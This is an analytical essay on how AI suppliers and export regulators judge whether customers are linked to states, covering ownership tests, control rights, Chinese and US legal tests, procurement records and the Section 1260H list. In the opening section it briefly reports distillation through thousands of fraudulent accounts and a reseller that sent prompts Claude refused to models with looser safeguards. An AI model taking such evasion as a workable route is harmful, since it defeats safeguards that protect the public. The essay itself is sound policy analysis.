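A supplier can also identify the account holder correctly but miss the state user one step further along the access chain. Anthropic accused Moonshot, a Chinese AI developer, of passing its customers' questions to Claude, presenting the answers as its own, and "distilling" them, or using them to train its own model. According to The Korea Times' *China, Iran among countries that have used AI to aid spying* (2026), Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which seemed to be in Singapore and Japan. That is about 55 requests per account, or five or six a day, which is no more than an ordinary subscriber might send.

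Each of those accounts would probably have passed an ownership test based on the details it gave. If Anthropic had traced all of them to Moonshot on the first day, the ultimate-parent test would have correctly caught Moonshot. But Moonshot's ownership doesn't show who typed the questions. If a county police office and a schoolteacher had both used Moonshot's chatbot that week, Claude might have answered both. Anthropic doesn't know whether Moonshot told its customers where their requests were going, so a state body could have used Claude without knowing it.

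Ownership tests also miss state-linked users who go through resellers, even when the resellers are open about what they sell. Anthropic found a reseller platform that got around its regional blocks to serve virologists with a state-sponsored grant. The virologists were working on changes that would give the chikungunya virus new abilities. When Claude refused some of their prompts, the platform sent those prompts to models with looser safeguards. Anthropic withheld the scientists' names and country and does not claim that they meant harm. The grant linked them to a state, and a check on the reseller's shareholders would not have found it.

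### New companies and old records

Legal entities are also easy to replace. Some listed companies have set up affiliates to trade without using the listed name, according to Kelley Drye's *BIS Extends Suspension Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). When the Affiliates Rule is in force, it covers a listed company's new subsidiary from its first day, whatever the subsidiary's name. It does not cover a new company that carries on the same work but whose shares belong to somebody else, such as a former employee or a business partner.

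Mint, carrying a Wall Street Journal report from June 2025, describes a Chinese AI developer that rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre, at first through a Singapore subsidiary. When Nvidia and its vendors began to check end users more strictly, the data centre asked the developer to switch to a Malaysian company. The developer registered one, with three Malaysian citizens as directors and an offshore holding company as its parent. The customer on paper had changed, but the servers stayed in the same data centre and the model still went to the same developer.

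Nothing in that story ties the developer to the Chinese state, and the rental may well have been lawful at the time. But it illustrates that an ownership test can fail because the records are incomplete or because the listed owner is standing in for someone else. If the developer owned the offshore company, an exporter who traced ownership to the top would have reached China, and the ultimate-parent test would have worked as BIS intended. In that case the problem was the registry document, which named the offshore parent and went no further. If a third person owned the offshore company as a favour, even complete records would have led the exporter to that person instead of the developer.

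Ownership records also go out of date. Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026) describes the filings of a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips. A Chinese video game company's Singapore unit changed its name to Megaspeed in March 2023. Its sole owner is now Swiftdata, a Singapore company formed in October 2023. Megaspeed's assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024. An exporter who traced ownership only as far as Swiftdata would have recorded a Singapore customer with a Singapore parent.

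The Wall Street Journal gives a different account of where the computing power went. According to ETV Bharat's *Chinese National Charged In Singapore Played Key Role In Megaspeed* (2026), the Journal reported that Megaspeed provided lawful offshore capacity to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, and that some of its servers later went to a Shanghai company in breach of US export controls. Megaspeed maintains that its business is lawful. Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, and the US Commerce Department blacklisted it in November 2026, three years after Swiftdata's formation.

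The department also blacklisted MSFusion, which shares a director with Megaspeed but belongs to a holding company in the Cayman Islands. MSFusion denies any "equity relationship" with Megaspeed, according to The Standard's *Megaspeed* (2026). The denial may be true, and if so, the 50 percent rule would not extend Megaspeed's restrictions to MSFusion, which is presumably why the department listed MSFusion by name.

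A milder form of the problem arises even when a company is honest and its register is up to date. The company can sign a contract with a defence ministry in an afternoon without changing its ownership, so the register stays accurate but doesn't show the new link to the state.

### Firms with the wrong address

Ownership tests also block customers who do nothing for any state. Mondaq's *Ignorance Is Not Bliss* (2026) warns exporters that the Affiliates Rule covers any sales office at least half owned by a listed company, even if the office is in another country, has a different name and does unrelated business. An office that only sells washing machines would therefore be subject to the same licence requirements as its parent's weapons business.

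This kind of mistake is limited, because the 50 percent rule starts from companies that the US government has named for a reason. Covering the Lima office also makes some sense, because the parent could use it to buy things for itself. Headquarters tests go much further, because they catch every company from an embargoed country, including those that have never had a government client. If a supplier turned away 1,000 such companies and 30 of them did state work, it would have refused the other 970 unnecessarily, with no way to tell which ones they were.

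A company refused service because of where it is based or who owns it can change that result only by moving or changing owners. Turning down every government contract, publishing its client list and opening its books would make no difference. The test therefore doesn't reward firms for keeping their distance from the state, although a supplier worried about state use should want more firms to do so.

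Refusing ordinary firms because of their ownership also weakens other evidence. Some of them will still want the service for routine work and will reach it through VPNs and relays. State security bureaus use the same routes, so the more such firms a supplier pushes onto them, the less using a VPN or relay suggests a link to the state.

### Why keep them

One advantage of ownership tests is that an exporter can look up a shareholding before the first prompt or shipment. OpenAI and Anthropic learned about the provincial contractor and the consultant in Bamako from use of their services, so only after that use had begun. By the time Anthropic banned the consultant, the agency could run its platform without Claude. Checking beforehand matters most for chips, which a supplier can't switch off the way it can close an account.

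Customers can also plan for ownership tests. The National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* advises exporters to map their customers' ownership before the Affiliates Rule returns in January 2027, review open orders, and check their contracts for clauses that require notice of a change of control. Exporters can do this without an investigator. A company that disputes the result of an ownership test can produce its share register, but it is hard to know what a company could produce to rebut a supplier's low-confidence judgement that it is a contractor for state security.

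Getting around an ownership test also costs more than a registration fee. To keep an affiliate outside the Affiliates Rule, a listed company has to give up a real stake in it, or trust someone else to hold that stake and not keep the profits.

While the ultimate-parent test was in doubt, some Chinese AI firms bought advanced chips through subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia, Tom's Hardware reported. One unnamed source put the number of chips in the hundreds of thousands. That figure is shaky, but a clear ownership rule can stop companies that buy openly through their own subsidiaries, or at least make them hide their ownership.

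The remaining argument is that headquarters may be a fair proxy for state links where a state can compel any firm. This argument is much stronger for some customers than for others, because compulsion matters only to the extent that the customer has something to hand over. Moonshot held its users' requests, some of which contained sensitive information, and a large store of Claude's answers. A toy maker that uses Claude for advertising copy has little to hand over except slogans.

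A rule built on this argument would be strict about large amounts of computing power and bulk access, and relaxed about small subscriptions. The remote access rule partly does this, since a data centre can serve Chinese companies without a new licence until their combined use passes the threshold. Anthropic's ownership rule makes no such distinction and excludes the toy maker's Dublin subsidiary just as it excludes Moonshot.

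## Control without majority ownership

A government can direct a company without holding most of its shares, and sometimes without holding any. In March 2009, the Obama administration forced out the chief executive of General Motors by threatening to withhold bailout money. It did not acquire its 60 percent stake until June, as Milhaupt and Zheng (2015) recount in *Beyond Ownership*. A search of GM's shareholders in April would therefore have missed the government's influence over the company.

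Control, the power to direct an organization's decisions, can come from many sources besides shares. Some appear in public records, but many exist only in private contracts.

### Ways to direct a company

A minority investor often negotiates the right to name directors or to veto certain decisions, such as the annual budget or a sale of the business. A veto is weaker than the power to direct the company, because it only lets the investor block plans. But the company needs a new budget every year, and managers who expect a veto will usually draft the budget with the investor's preferences in mind.

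Governments sometimes attach such rights to a single special share, often called a golden share. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in June 2025, the US government received one share that lets it veto moves such as shifting production or jobs abroad. Britain holds a special share in the arms maker BAE Systems, whose chief executive must be British. Reuters reported in 2021 that a company owned by three Chinese state bodies had bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main domestic subsidiary and named one of the subsidiary's three directors. TikTok, which ByteDance owned, said the stake did not affect business outside China.

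The size of a stake can be a poor guide to the power that comes with it. The US government took about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025 without a board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. It has less say over Intel than over U.S. Steel, in which it holds one share.

Chinese companies may also have a Communist Party committee. The party's constitution calls for a party organisation wherever three or more members work, and company law requires firms to accommodate its activities. In a state-owned company, the committee discusses and decides major questions. Its formal role in a private company is narrower, mainly to see that the firm obeys the law and to look after party members. In practice, some committees probably do little more than organise study sessions while others have a say in hiring, so the existence of a committee doesn't show how much influence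 it has.

A contract can give control of a company without any shares in it. Many Chinese internet companies have raised foreign money through a foreign holding company that controls the Chinese business by contract. Bai, Hsieh and colleagues (2021), in *The Rise of State-Connected Private Owners in China*, note that such holding companies don't appear among the owners in China's company register. A state body could control a firm through similar contracts, for example by taking over its management or lending to it on conditions.

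A licence gives a regulator power over a company that needs it to operate. Chinese firms must pass a security assessment and register their algorithm before offering the public a chatbot capable of shaping opinion, and regulators can suspend the service. American firms are also exposed to government power. Anthropic switched off two models because of an order from the Commerce Department. Regulators mostly use these powers to enforce their own rules. The powers are evidence of state use only if officials grant permission in exchange for something those rules don't require.

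### Laws that compel cooperation

People who claim that any Chinese company could be made to work for the state usually cite China's National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 requires organisations and citizens to "support, assist and cooperate with" state intelligence work, in accordance with law, and to keep what they learn of it secret. Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to request that help.

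Lawyers dispute how far the duty to assist in Article 7 of China's intelligence law reaches. The Chinese firm Zhong Lun, in a 2018 opinion for the telecoms company Huawei, argued that Chinese law did not let the government order manufacturers to plant back doors, and that the intelligence law did not bind Huawei's subsidiaries abroad. Supporters of this reading point to the words "in accordance with law" and to Article 8, which requires intelligence work to respect the rights of individuals and organisations. Donald Clarke, a scholar of Chinese law at George Washington University, replied in 2019 that the opinion addressed the wording of statutes but not whether a company could refuse in practice. Jeremy Daum of Yale, who translates Chinese law, thinks foreign readers make too much of Article 7 because the security services' power over firms doesn't depend on it.

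Clarke and Daum are more convincing on the point that matters to a supplier. If courts can't stop a security service, careful drafting in Article 8 gives the supplier little reassurance, and repealing Article 7 would change little.

Other states also have compulsory powers. Under Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the government can secretly require communications providers to help it monitor foreigners abroad. Britain can order companies to maintain the ability to hand over communications and forbid them to disclose the order. American and British companies can challenge these orders before judges or specialist tribunals. This is a real difference from China, though outsiders would seldom learn of a challenge.

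### Four legal tests

Several areas of law unrelated to AI have tests for when one body controls another. Four of these tests are useful here, although they serve different purposes.

**EU sanctions.** The Council of the European Union adopts the EU's sanctions and publishes non-binding guidance on applying them. Its *EU Best Practices for the effective implementation of restrictive measures* (2024) treats a listed person as owning a company if they hold at least half of it. It also gives eight criteria for control, any one of which is enough unless the company can show otherwise. Three concern the board and shareholder votes: having the right to appoint or remove most directors, having in fact appointed most of them, and commanding a majority of votes through an agreement with other shareholders. Two concern "dominant influence", held either by contractual right or in fact, for instance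 through a front company. The other three are having a right to use the company's assets, running the company and the listed person's own business as one with joint accounts, and sharing or guaranteeing the company's debts.

The Council also describes warning signs that justify a closer look. One is a listed person who holds 40 percent of a company whose other shareholders hold 10 percent each. Another is a former owner who sold shortly before being sanctioned and can buy the company back on easy terms. A third is a small sale that brings the seller just below the threshold. The Council separately considers whether a company acts on behalf of a listed person or at its direction, which the company can do without being owned or controlled by that person.

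Under US industrial security rules, an American company that wants access to classified information must show that it is free of foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, sets out the rule under *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)*. A company is under FOCI if a foreign interest has the power to decide matters affecting its management or operations in a way that could expose classified information or harm classified work. That power may come from shares, contracts or influence over the choice of even one director. DCSA, the Pentagon agency that vets contractors, says in *Foreign Ownership, Control or Influence* that the power counts "whether or not exercised".

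There is no ownership threshold. Officials weigh eight factors together: any record of espionage against American targets; any record of unauthorised technology transfer; compliance with US law; the sensitivity of the information; the source and extent of the foreign interest, including minority stakes; security agreements with the country concerned; ownership or control by a foreign government; and anything else that shows an ability to influence the company. A company that fails this assessment can try to fix the problem, for example by ending a foreign loan, isolating the unit that does classified work, or transferring the foreign owner's votes to American trustees with security clearances.

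The World Trade Organization's subsidy rules apply to money from a government or "any public body". The United States had treated majority state-owned Chinese companies as public bodies because the state controlled them. In 2011 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that a public body must possess, exercise or be vested with governmental authority, and that majority ownership alone did not establish this. It accepted that China's state-owned commercial banks were public bodies, on evidence that they had to support government industrial policy, but rejected the US finding that state-owned suppliers of steel and other materials were public bodies.

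The US government has never accepted the ruling. It argues that a company should count as a public body if a government controls it, since otherwise a state can pass subsidies through companies that hold no official powers. In a 2012 memorandum, the US Commerce Department reserved the option of treating a Chinese company with little or no state ownership as a public body if the Chinese government exercised "meaningful control" over it. The Appellate Body lost its quorum in December 2019, so it can't settle the matter.

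The UN's International Law Commission adopted rules on state responsibility in 2001. Article 8 attributes a private person's conduct to a state if the person carried it out on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control. Any one of the three is sufficient.

Courts have disagreed about how much control over a group makes a state responsible for its conduct. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the United States was not responsible for abuses by the Nicaraguan contra rebels, although it had financed, trained and equipped them and helped choose their targets. Responsibility would have required "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses happened. In the *Tadić* case of 1999, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a looser standard, "overall control", for organised armed groups. A state met that standard if it funded a group and helped plan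 its general activities, even without ordering specific acts. The International Court of Justice rejected the looser standard for state responsibility in 2007, in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia, because it would make states responsible for conduct too loosely connected to them.

### The Singapore firm with two new facts

The Singapore firm from the ownership examples passed every ownership test because its founders hold 55 percent. Suppose that company L, which holds its interest through the fund, can veto the firm's budget and appoints its technical head, and that the EU has sanctioned both L and M.

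Under the EU guidance, L's new rights don't clearly meet any of the eight criteria. L can block spending but can't order it, and the technical head is one manager among several. The founders could answer that they choose the board and run the business. The closest criterion is dominant influence in fact, and the outcome would depend on how often the founders have given way to L. Sanctions officials look at who can get at a company's assets. EU competition officials focus on who can shape its strategy, and they would probably be quicker to find control, since the European Commission's 2008 guidance on mergers treats a veto over the budget as a typical sign of joint control.

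The FOCI rules apply only to American companies, but an American company with the same shareholders and the same agreement would fail them. The agreement would let L decide matters affecting the company's operations, and the technical head L appoints would usually have access to every system. The company would fail even if L had never used its veto. It could pass by persuading L to give up the right to appoint the technical head and by keeping classified work away from anyone L had chosen.

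The firm is not a public body in WTO law, because no government has given it any authority. Under the American reading, its status would depend on whether the Chinese government controls L. The example doesn't establish that, since a company isn't part of the government just because it is headquartered in China and on the Entity List. The law of state responsibility leads to the same answer for now, because L's rights give it influence over the firm but no state has instructed anyone to do anything.

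| Test | Result for the firm | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| EU sanctions guidance | Unclear, probably not controlled | L gains a right to use the firm's servers |
| US industrial security | Under foreign control or influence | L gives up the veto and the appointment |
| WTO public body | No | A government gives the firm official functions |
| State responsibility | No | A ministry's instructions reach the firm's staff |

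Suppose a ministry then asks L to have a batch of intercepted emails translated. L passes the request to the technical head, who has two engineers run them through a rented AI model. If investigators can prove the instruction, that work counts as the state's under Article 8, but the firm's other work does not. L's shareholding, veto and power of appointment are unchanged, so the FOCI result is too. The EU could treat the firm as acting at L's direction without deciding whether L controls it.

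The law of state responsibility is the closest match for attributing a particular use of AI, because a state-linked end user is someone who uses the AI service on a state's behalf. That law covers people who act on a state's instructions as well as those under its control. The consultant in Mali would meet the instructions test if the intelligence agency asked for the platform and specified what it should do, even though the agency had no power over the consultant beyond that job. But courts set a high standard of proof because they are holding a state liable for a breach of international law. A supplier needs much less evidence to justify asking a customer a few more questions. The FOCI factors are better suited to deciding when to ask, because officials designed them to estimate risk before anything has gone wrong.

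The FOCI approach would be far too broad as a definition, though. Nearly every company with a foreign lender, landlord or large customer is open to some foreign influence, and a supplier that treated all of them as agents of foreign states would lose most of its customers.

### What studies of Chinese firms have found

Milhaupt and Zheng argue that the Chinese state has less control over state-owned firms, and more control over private ones, than its shareholdings suggest. It collects little or no dividend income from the companies it owns, often fails to get them to carry out its decisions, and influences them mainly as a regulator. Large private firms, much like state-owned ones, receive subsidies, stay close to officials and help carry out official policy. Milhaupt and Zheng conclude that ownership is a misleading guide to a firm's relationship with the state, though they don't claim it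 is irrelevant.

Milhaupt and Zheng attribute large firms' success to winning favour and protection from officials, a process they call capture. This makes it harder to infer state control from political ties. A founder with friends in the provincial government may be taking orders from them or getting regulations changed to suit the company. Milhaupt and Zheng also note that managers of both state-owned and private firms resist policies that hurt them.

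Bai and colleagues used the registration records of all Chinese firms to measure one kind of tie. They traced each firm's owners through layers of holding companies until they reached a person, a state body or another final owner. They call a private owner "directly connected" if it shares a joint venture with a state owner and each holds at least 10 percent. Private owners whose only link to the state is a venture with a connected private owner are "indirectly connected". The percentages below are for 2019, with private owners ranked by registered capital, the money owners commit to their firms.

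| Rank among private owners | Directly connected | Connected directly or indirectly |
|---|---|---|
| Top 100 | 65% | 78% |
| 101 to 1,000 | 63% | 78% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 44% | 70% |
| 10,001 to 100,000 | 17% | 58% |
| Below 100,000 | 0.2% | 6% |

Between 2000 and 2019, the number of directly connected owners almost tripled to more than 100,000, and the number of indirectly connected owners grew about fiftyfold to 3.5 million. Connected owners account for almost all of the increase in private owners' share of registered capital over the period. SCCEI's *The Rise of the State-Connected Private Sector in China*, a summary from a Stanford research centre, suggests that these ties may have helped the private sector grow.

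These ownership ties don't measure control. The family behind East Hope, a metals and animal feed group, had stakes of at least 10 percent in 236 companies in 2019. It owned 210 of them outright, and only 14 were joint ventures with state owners. Five state-owned firms co-own one of the joint ventures, a bauxite mining company, but they have no obvious say over software purchases at the family's other companies. Indirect ties can be even weaker, since more than 1.5 million owners were more than five steps away from a state owner.

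The records also omit some ties that give the state power over a company. The study counts only stakes of at least 10 percent, so it would exclude the state's 1 percent special share in ByteDance's subsidiary, even though that share comes with a board seat. It would also exclude a veto that a state body held by contract.

A state partner does little to distinguish a very large Chinese customer, since about two-thirds of its peers have one too. A direct partnership is a better reason to look closely at a small owner, since only one in 500 has one. But most directly connected owners are small, because small owners are so numerous. The percentages in the table imply that only about 20,000 of the more than 100,000 directly connected owners rank in the top 100,000. A supplier that investigated every directly connected owner would spend most of its time on minor ventures. The data are also now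 seven years old.

### What a supplier can see

An AI supplier can learn some of these facts without asking the firm. Singapore's company register would show the firm's directors and M's 15 percent. It would name the fund as the holder of the other 30 percent but might not show that L is behind the fund. The firm's website probably names the technical head but not who appointed them. The veto would normally be in a shareholders' agreement, which companies keep private. Special shares in Chinese companies often appear in the Chinese register, and listed companies tend to mention their party committees in their reports. Instructions from officials are the hardest to find from outside, although a careless user may paste them into a prompt.

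A supplier can also ask customers who controls them. American companies seeking a security clearance must fill in a form about their foreign interests. According to National Law Review's *Foreign Buyers Do Make a Difference*, they must also report later changes, such as a foreign interest gaining control over the appointment of directors. A supplier could similarly ask on its sign-up form who can veto the customer's budget and who, other than its board, chooses its senior staff. These questions would cover the Singapore firm's agreement with L. The answers would be less reliable than a contractor's, because lying to the US government on such a form can be a crime, while a customer that lies to a chatbot company mostly risks losing its account.

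The remote access rule already requires data centre operators abroad that want advanced American chips to ask who controls their customers. The operators may therefore know more about this than the company whose model a customer is running.

Stakes held by listed companies don't bring a company under BIS's Affiliates Rule if they total less than 50 percent. But in the rule's explanatory text in the Federal Register, BIS called significant minority ownership by a listed company a red flag, along with "overlapping board membership or other indicia of control". BIS cited the risk of diversion to the listed company and noted that ownership data are hard to get in some countries. Exporters should "act with caution" even below 50 percent, and also when they deal with a listed company's parent, according to Mondaq's *New US Commerce Department Global License Requirements For Transactions Involving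 Affiliates* (2025).

A red flag obliges the exporter to find out more, though it doesn't by itself create a licence requirement. An exporter who ships without inquiring will struggle to claim ignorance if the goods end up with the listed company. Even while the Affiliates Rule is suspended, an exporter can't safely ignore a listed company's director sitting on a customer's board.

L's interest in the Singapore firm would raise such a flag, and its power to appoint the technical head would add to the concern. An exporter, or an AI supplier following the same practice, could ask for the shareholders' agreement, the technical head's employment contract and a list of everyone with administrator access. If L only approves the founders' choice of technical head and has never blocked a budget, the supplier might reasonably continue the service. Continuing would be harder to justify if the technical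 head is still on L's payroll, or if someone at L can log in to the firm's account.

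## State money: investment, subsidy and contracts

A government can pay a company as an investor, a subsidiser or a customer, and few of these payments have anything to do with AI. A supplier that learns a customer receives state money still has to work out what the state gets in return.

An investor gets shares. A province that buys 8 percent of a software firm gains when the firm does well and may get some say in its decisions, but the firm's engineers aren't writing anything for the province. A subsidiser pays for something such as a research project or a new factory, but usually doesn't receive what the firm produces. A customer gets what it ordered, so if a police force buys a system for transcribing phone calls and the engineers build it with a rented AI model, the police benefit from that use of the model.

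A contract is usually stronger evidence of state-linked use than a grant, but there are exceptions. A contract to run an army canteen has little bearing on the caterer's chatbot subscription, while a defence research grant may oblige the holder to hand over code and data. A payer can also be both investor and customer. In-Q-Tel, a non-profit that invests for the CIA and other American agencies, usually buys a stake in a firm while also paying it to adapt its product for those agencies.

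McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), report that Sichuan Tengden, a Chinese drone maker that opened in 2016, received large investments from the regional governments of Fujian and Guangxi. The firm also holds the title of "Little Giant", which the industry ministry gives to promising specialised firms and which often brings subsidies. It sold a combat drone to the Chinese army's Rocket Force, which has flown it on reconnaissance around Japan and Taiwan. Only the sale shows that the military uses the firm's work, because a purely civilian manufacturer could also have received the investments and the title.

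### Tracing the money

Contracts leave the best records because governments have to advertise to get bids. The Chinese army's award notices list the product, the winner and up to three bidders, and about three-quarters of the AI-related ones give a price. The US government publishes its contracts and grants in one database, USAspending. Classified purchases are missing from both countries' public records.

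State investment takes more steps to find. In China, much of it goes through guidance funds, which governments set up to invest public money, often alongside private money, in industries they favour. A firm's entry in the company register may show only the name of the fund, which is usually a partnership. An investigator then has to open the fund's own entry to see its partners, one of which may be another fund.

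The main sources on subsidies are annual reports and grant databases. Companies listed on Chinese stock exchanges itemise the government grants they receive, and the European Union publishes its research grants in a database called CORDIS. Small private firms often publish no accounts, and some help, such as free office space from a city government, may not appear anywhere.

Accurate investment records can still be misread. In June 2026 the US Defense Department named WuXi AppTec, a Chinese company that does research and manufacturing for drug makers, as a "Chinese military company". According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), one reason was that a fund linked to AVIC, the state aircraft maker, supposedly held 5.32 percent of WuXi. That figure was actually the share of the fund's money invested in WuXi.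 The fund owned about 0.001 percent of the company, as National Law Review's *BIOSECURE Act Update* explains.

The two percentages can differ that much because the fund is tiny compared with the company. A $20 million fund that puts $1 million into a company worth $100 billion has invested 5 percent of its money and owns 0.001 percent of the company.

### Private suppliers to the Chinese army

McFaul and colleagues used procurement records to identify who sells AI to the Chinese military. They searched notices from January 2023 to December 2024 for Chinese terms such as "machine learning" and "swarm". They sorted the results twice, once with a longer list of keywords and once by asking an OpenAI model whether each product fitted their definition, and a person resolved the cases where the two results differed. The definition covers drones, simulators and data processing as well as language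 models, but excludes medical systems.

This produced 2,857 award notices. Of the 3,789 organisations that had bid, 1,560 won at least one contract. The researchers looked up the websites and registration records of those that had won two or more, and credited a subsidiary's contracts to its parent if the subsidiary named one. That left 338 organisations.

| Type of supplier | Number | Disclosed contract value | Average contract |
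|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| Companies reporting no state ownership | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

Companies that reported no state ownership made up 72 percent of these suppliers. They won 764 contracts, more than either other group, but earned about a quarter of the disclosed money because their contracts were smaller. Two-thirds opened after 2010, and 208 of the 243 had less than $10 million in registered capital. The great majority face no US sanctions.

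The 72 percent of suppliers in this category can still have state ties, because the category relies on what firms say about themselves. It includes Tengden despite its regional government investors. McFaul and colleagues say that many of the firms almost certainly have indirect or hidden ties to the state. They did not classify the roughly 1,200 organisations that won a single contract. A higher share of those are probably private, since private firms were most common among the suppliers with fewer contracts.

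iFlytek Digital had the most contracts of any private firm, with 20, including orders for a speech processing and translation system. Its former parent, the speech recognition company iFlytek, has been on the Entity List since 2019 and reportedly sold its shares in the firm in 2021. The new owners included iFlytek executives. After that sale, a 50 percent rule would not extend iFlytek's listing to the firm unless the executives were also on the list, but the firm's contracts appear in the procurement records.

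The records also include universities with no reputation for military work. East China Normal University, which an Australian think tank's tracker of Chinese universities rates as low risk, won five contracts, including one for software to help unmanned vehicles interpret their surroundings.

An award notice shows that a firm has a military customer, but not whether it used an AI service to do the work. An AI supplier can check the winners' names against its customer list and look more closely at any that match. Finding no match is much less informative. The notices exclude classified contracts, and the notices that list a price total only $535.5 million over two years, while China's military budget is several hundred billion dollars a year.

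In a 2026 follow-up, CSET researchers studied the Chinese army's requests for bids, which describe what it wants to buy. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* reports that the products requested range from drone swarms and deepfake tools to systems that make decisions on their own. A request gives more detail than an award about a product's purpose, so matching the two could show what a little-known company was building and for which unit.

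### Revenue dependence

Revenue dependence is a firm's revenue from state contracts divided by its total revenue. If a firm earns $2 million, $1.5 million of it from police forces, its dependence is 75 percent, and much of its AI use probably serves the police. Some of this data is public, because American accounting rules require large listed companies to report any customer that brings in 10 percent or more of revenue. The companies need not name the customer, and a national government counts as one customer.

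Where that isn't available, sales by country can set an upper limit on how much a company depends on state customers. WuXi earned about 15 percent of its 2025 revenue in China and 70 percent in the United States, according to an executive's declaration to the court. Even if every customer in China had been a state body, those customers would have provided only about 15 percent of WuXi's revenue.

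Subcontracting hides some state revenue. Suppose the Singapore firm from the earlier examples earns $10 million a year. A defence ministry pays it $1 million directly, which is 10 percent of its revenue. Another $3 million comes from a private systems integrator that does 80 percent of its business with the same ministry. If the firm's work for the integrator splits the same way, $2.4 million of that comes from the ministry, and the ministry's total share of the firm's revenue is 34 percent. The firm may not know this, because the integrator has no reason to tell it.

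A small share of a company's revenue can also be a large sum. A cloud company with $20 billion in revenue that earns 1 percent of it from an army receives $200 million a year, about twice what all 243 private firms in the CSET study earned from their disclosed contracts over two years. A supplier that ranked its customers only by the share of revenue they earn from the state would put the cloud company near the bottom.

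Revenue dependence is also calculated for the whole firm, while an AI account may belong to one team. If the Singapore firm bought the service only for its ministry project, all of its AI use would be for the ministry, despite a revenue dependence of 10 or 34 percent. Revenue dependence is better for choosing which customers to ask about their state contracts than for deciding which of them are state-linked.

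### The Section 1260H list

The US Defense Department lists "Chinese military companies" based on affiliation and state support as well as ownership. Section 1260H of the defence authorisation law for 2021 requires it to publish the list every year. To be listed, a company must operate in the United States, directly or indirectly, and qualify in one of two ways.

The first is a relationship with the Chinese military, police or intelligence services, or with one of three civilian bodies: the industry ministry (MIIT), the commission that supervises centrally owned state companies (SASAC), and the agency that oversees defence science (SASTIND). It is enough for a company to be owned or controlled by one of these bodies, or to act as its agent. Since December 2024 it has also been enough to be "affiliated with" one, which the law defines as being "in close formal or informal association".

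A company also qualifies if it is a "military-civil fusion contributor" to China's defence industry. Military-civil fusion is China's policy of drawing on civilian firms and universities for military purposes. The grounds for counting a company as a contributor include knowingly receiving government help connected with military industrial planning, being affiliated with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), and being located in a military-civil fusion zone.

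The June 2026 edition added 65 companies and removed 10, for a total of 188, according to Mondaq's *US Department of War Expands Section 1260H List* (2026). The additions include Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, three large companies with AI businesses. The Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) gives the reasons for each in a sentence or two. Alibaba and Baidu are "indirectly affiliated" with SASAC and contribute to military-civil fusion through affiliation with MIIT. BYD has ties to the same two bodies and to a fusion zone. Tencent, added in 2025, is listed for an indirect affiliation with the army.

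The notice doesn't specify what those affiliations are. MIIT regulates China's internet and manufacturing industries, so every large technology company deals with it. If a joint venture with a state-owned company counts as affiliation with SASAC, the test could cover much of Chinese business, since most of the country's largest private owners have a state partner.

The department also treats the Little Giant title as state help connected with military planning. It cites only that title for listing Autel Robotics, a drone maker, and only that title and a similar one for JA Solar, a solar panel maker. More than 10,000 Chinese firms are Little Giants. Tengden, which makes a combat drone, is one of them, but a supplier can learn very little from the title alone about whom a firm works for.

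The list is so broad that being on it is weak evidence that a company uses AI for the state. The reason a company was listed can be better evidence. Chengdu JOUAV, another drone maker, is on the list for direct affiliation with the army, and it won 12 contracts in the CSET data.

Section 1260H mainly limits what the US government may buy from or fund at listed companies. Unlike the Treasury's list of blocked persons, it does not freeze a company's assets or forbid Americans to trade with it. Since 30 June 2026 the Defense Department has been barred from signing contracts with listed companies, and in 2027 it must also stop buying their products through third parties. The Department of Homeland Security and some Energy Department programmes have similar restrictions. Section 1260H does not stop an American AI company from selling a subscription to Alibaba, though the supplier's own rules might.

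Listed companies could face tougher measures. The President must now report to Congress every two years on whether any of them also belong on a Treasury list that restricts American investment, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology, Automotive and Biotechnology Firms* (2026). Private companies sometimes act sooner. Within weeks of WuXi's listing, customers had cancelled contracts and moved their work to competitors.

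WuXi sued, and on 7 August 2026 the judge ordered the department not to give effect to the listing while the case continued. The department's other two reasons, medical studies with a military hospital and with universities under SASTIND, were no better than the 5.32 percent stake. The approvals for those studies listed WuXi only as a "Third-Party Laboratory", separate from the institutions that ran the research. In November the department removed WuXi from the list "without prejudice to relisting", according to *WuXi AppTec removed from US military company list after court order* (Zhang, 2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

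DJI, the world's largest drone maker, won a narrower victory a week after WuXi's. The department had argued that DJI's official status as a technology centre brought it tax breaks, cash subsidies and money from state funds, according to RadarOnline's *Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Forced Back Into Court Over Secret Evidence* (2026). CNA's *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon's blacklist* reports that the appeals court rejected DJI's claim that there was no evidence of such help. But the court found no public explanation of how DJI contributed to China's defence industry, because the department had kept its reasoning classified. The lower court may now read the classified record and could still uphold the listing. The appeals court treated receiving help from a state and contributing to it as separate facts that each need evidence.

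On 18 August the same appeals court ruled for Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars. Judge Garcia (2026) held in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* that the department must show a company the unclassified evidence and let it respond before listing it. The department had objected that a company with advance warning could spin off assets or hide its owners. Garcia answered that the department had not explained how a publicly traded company already on the list would do so. The objection would be stronger for a small private firm that nobody had yet accused. In WuXi's case, advance notice would have helped both sides. The company had met officials twice and denied any state ownership, but it first saw the department's report during the lawsuit, too late to correct the 5.32 percent figure before the listing.

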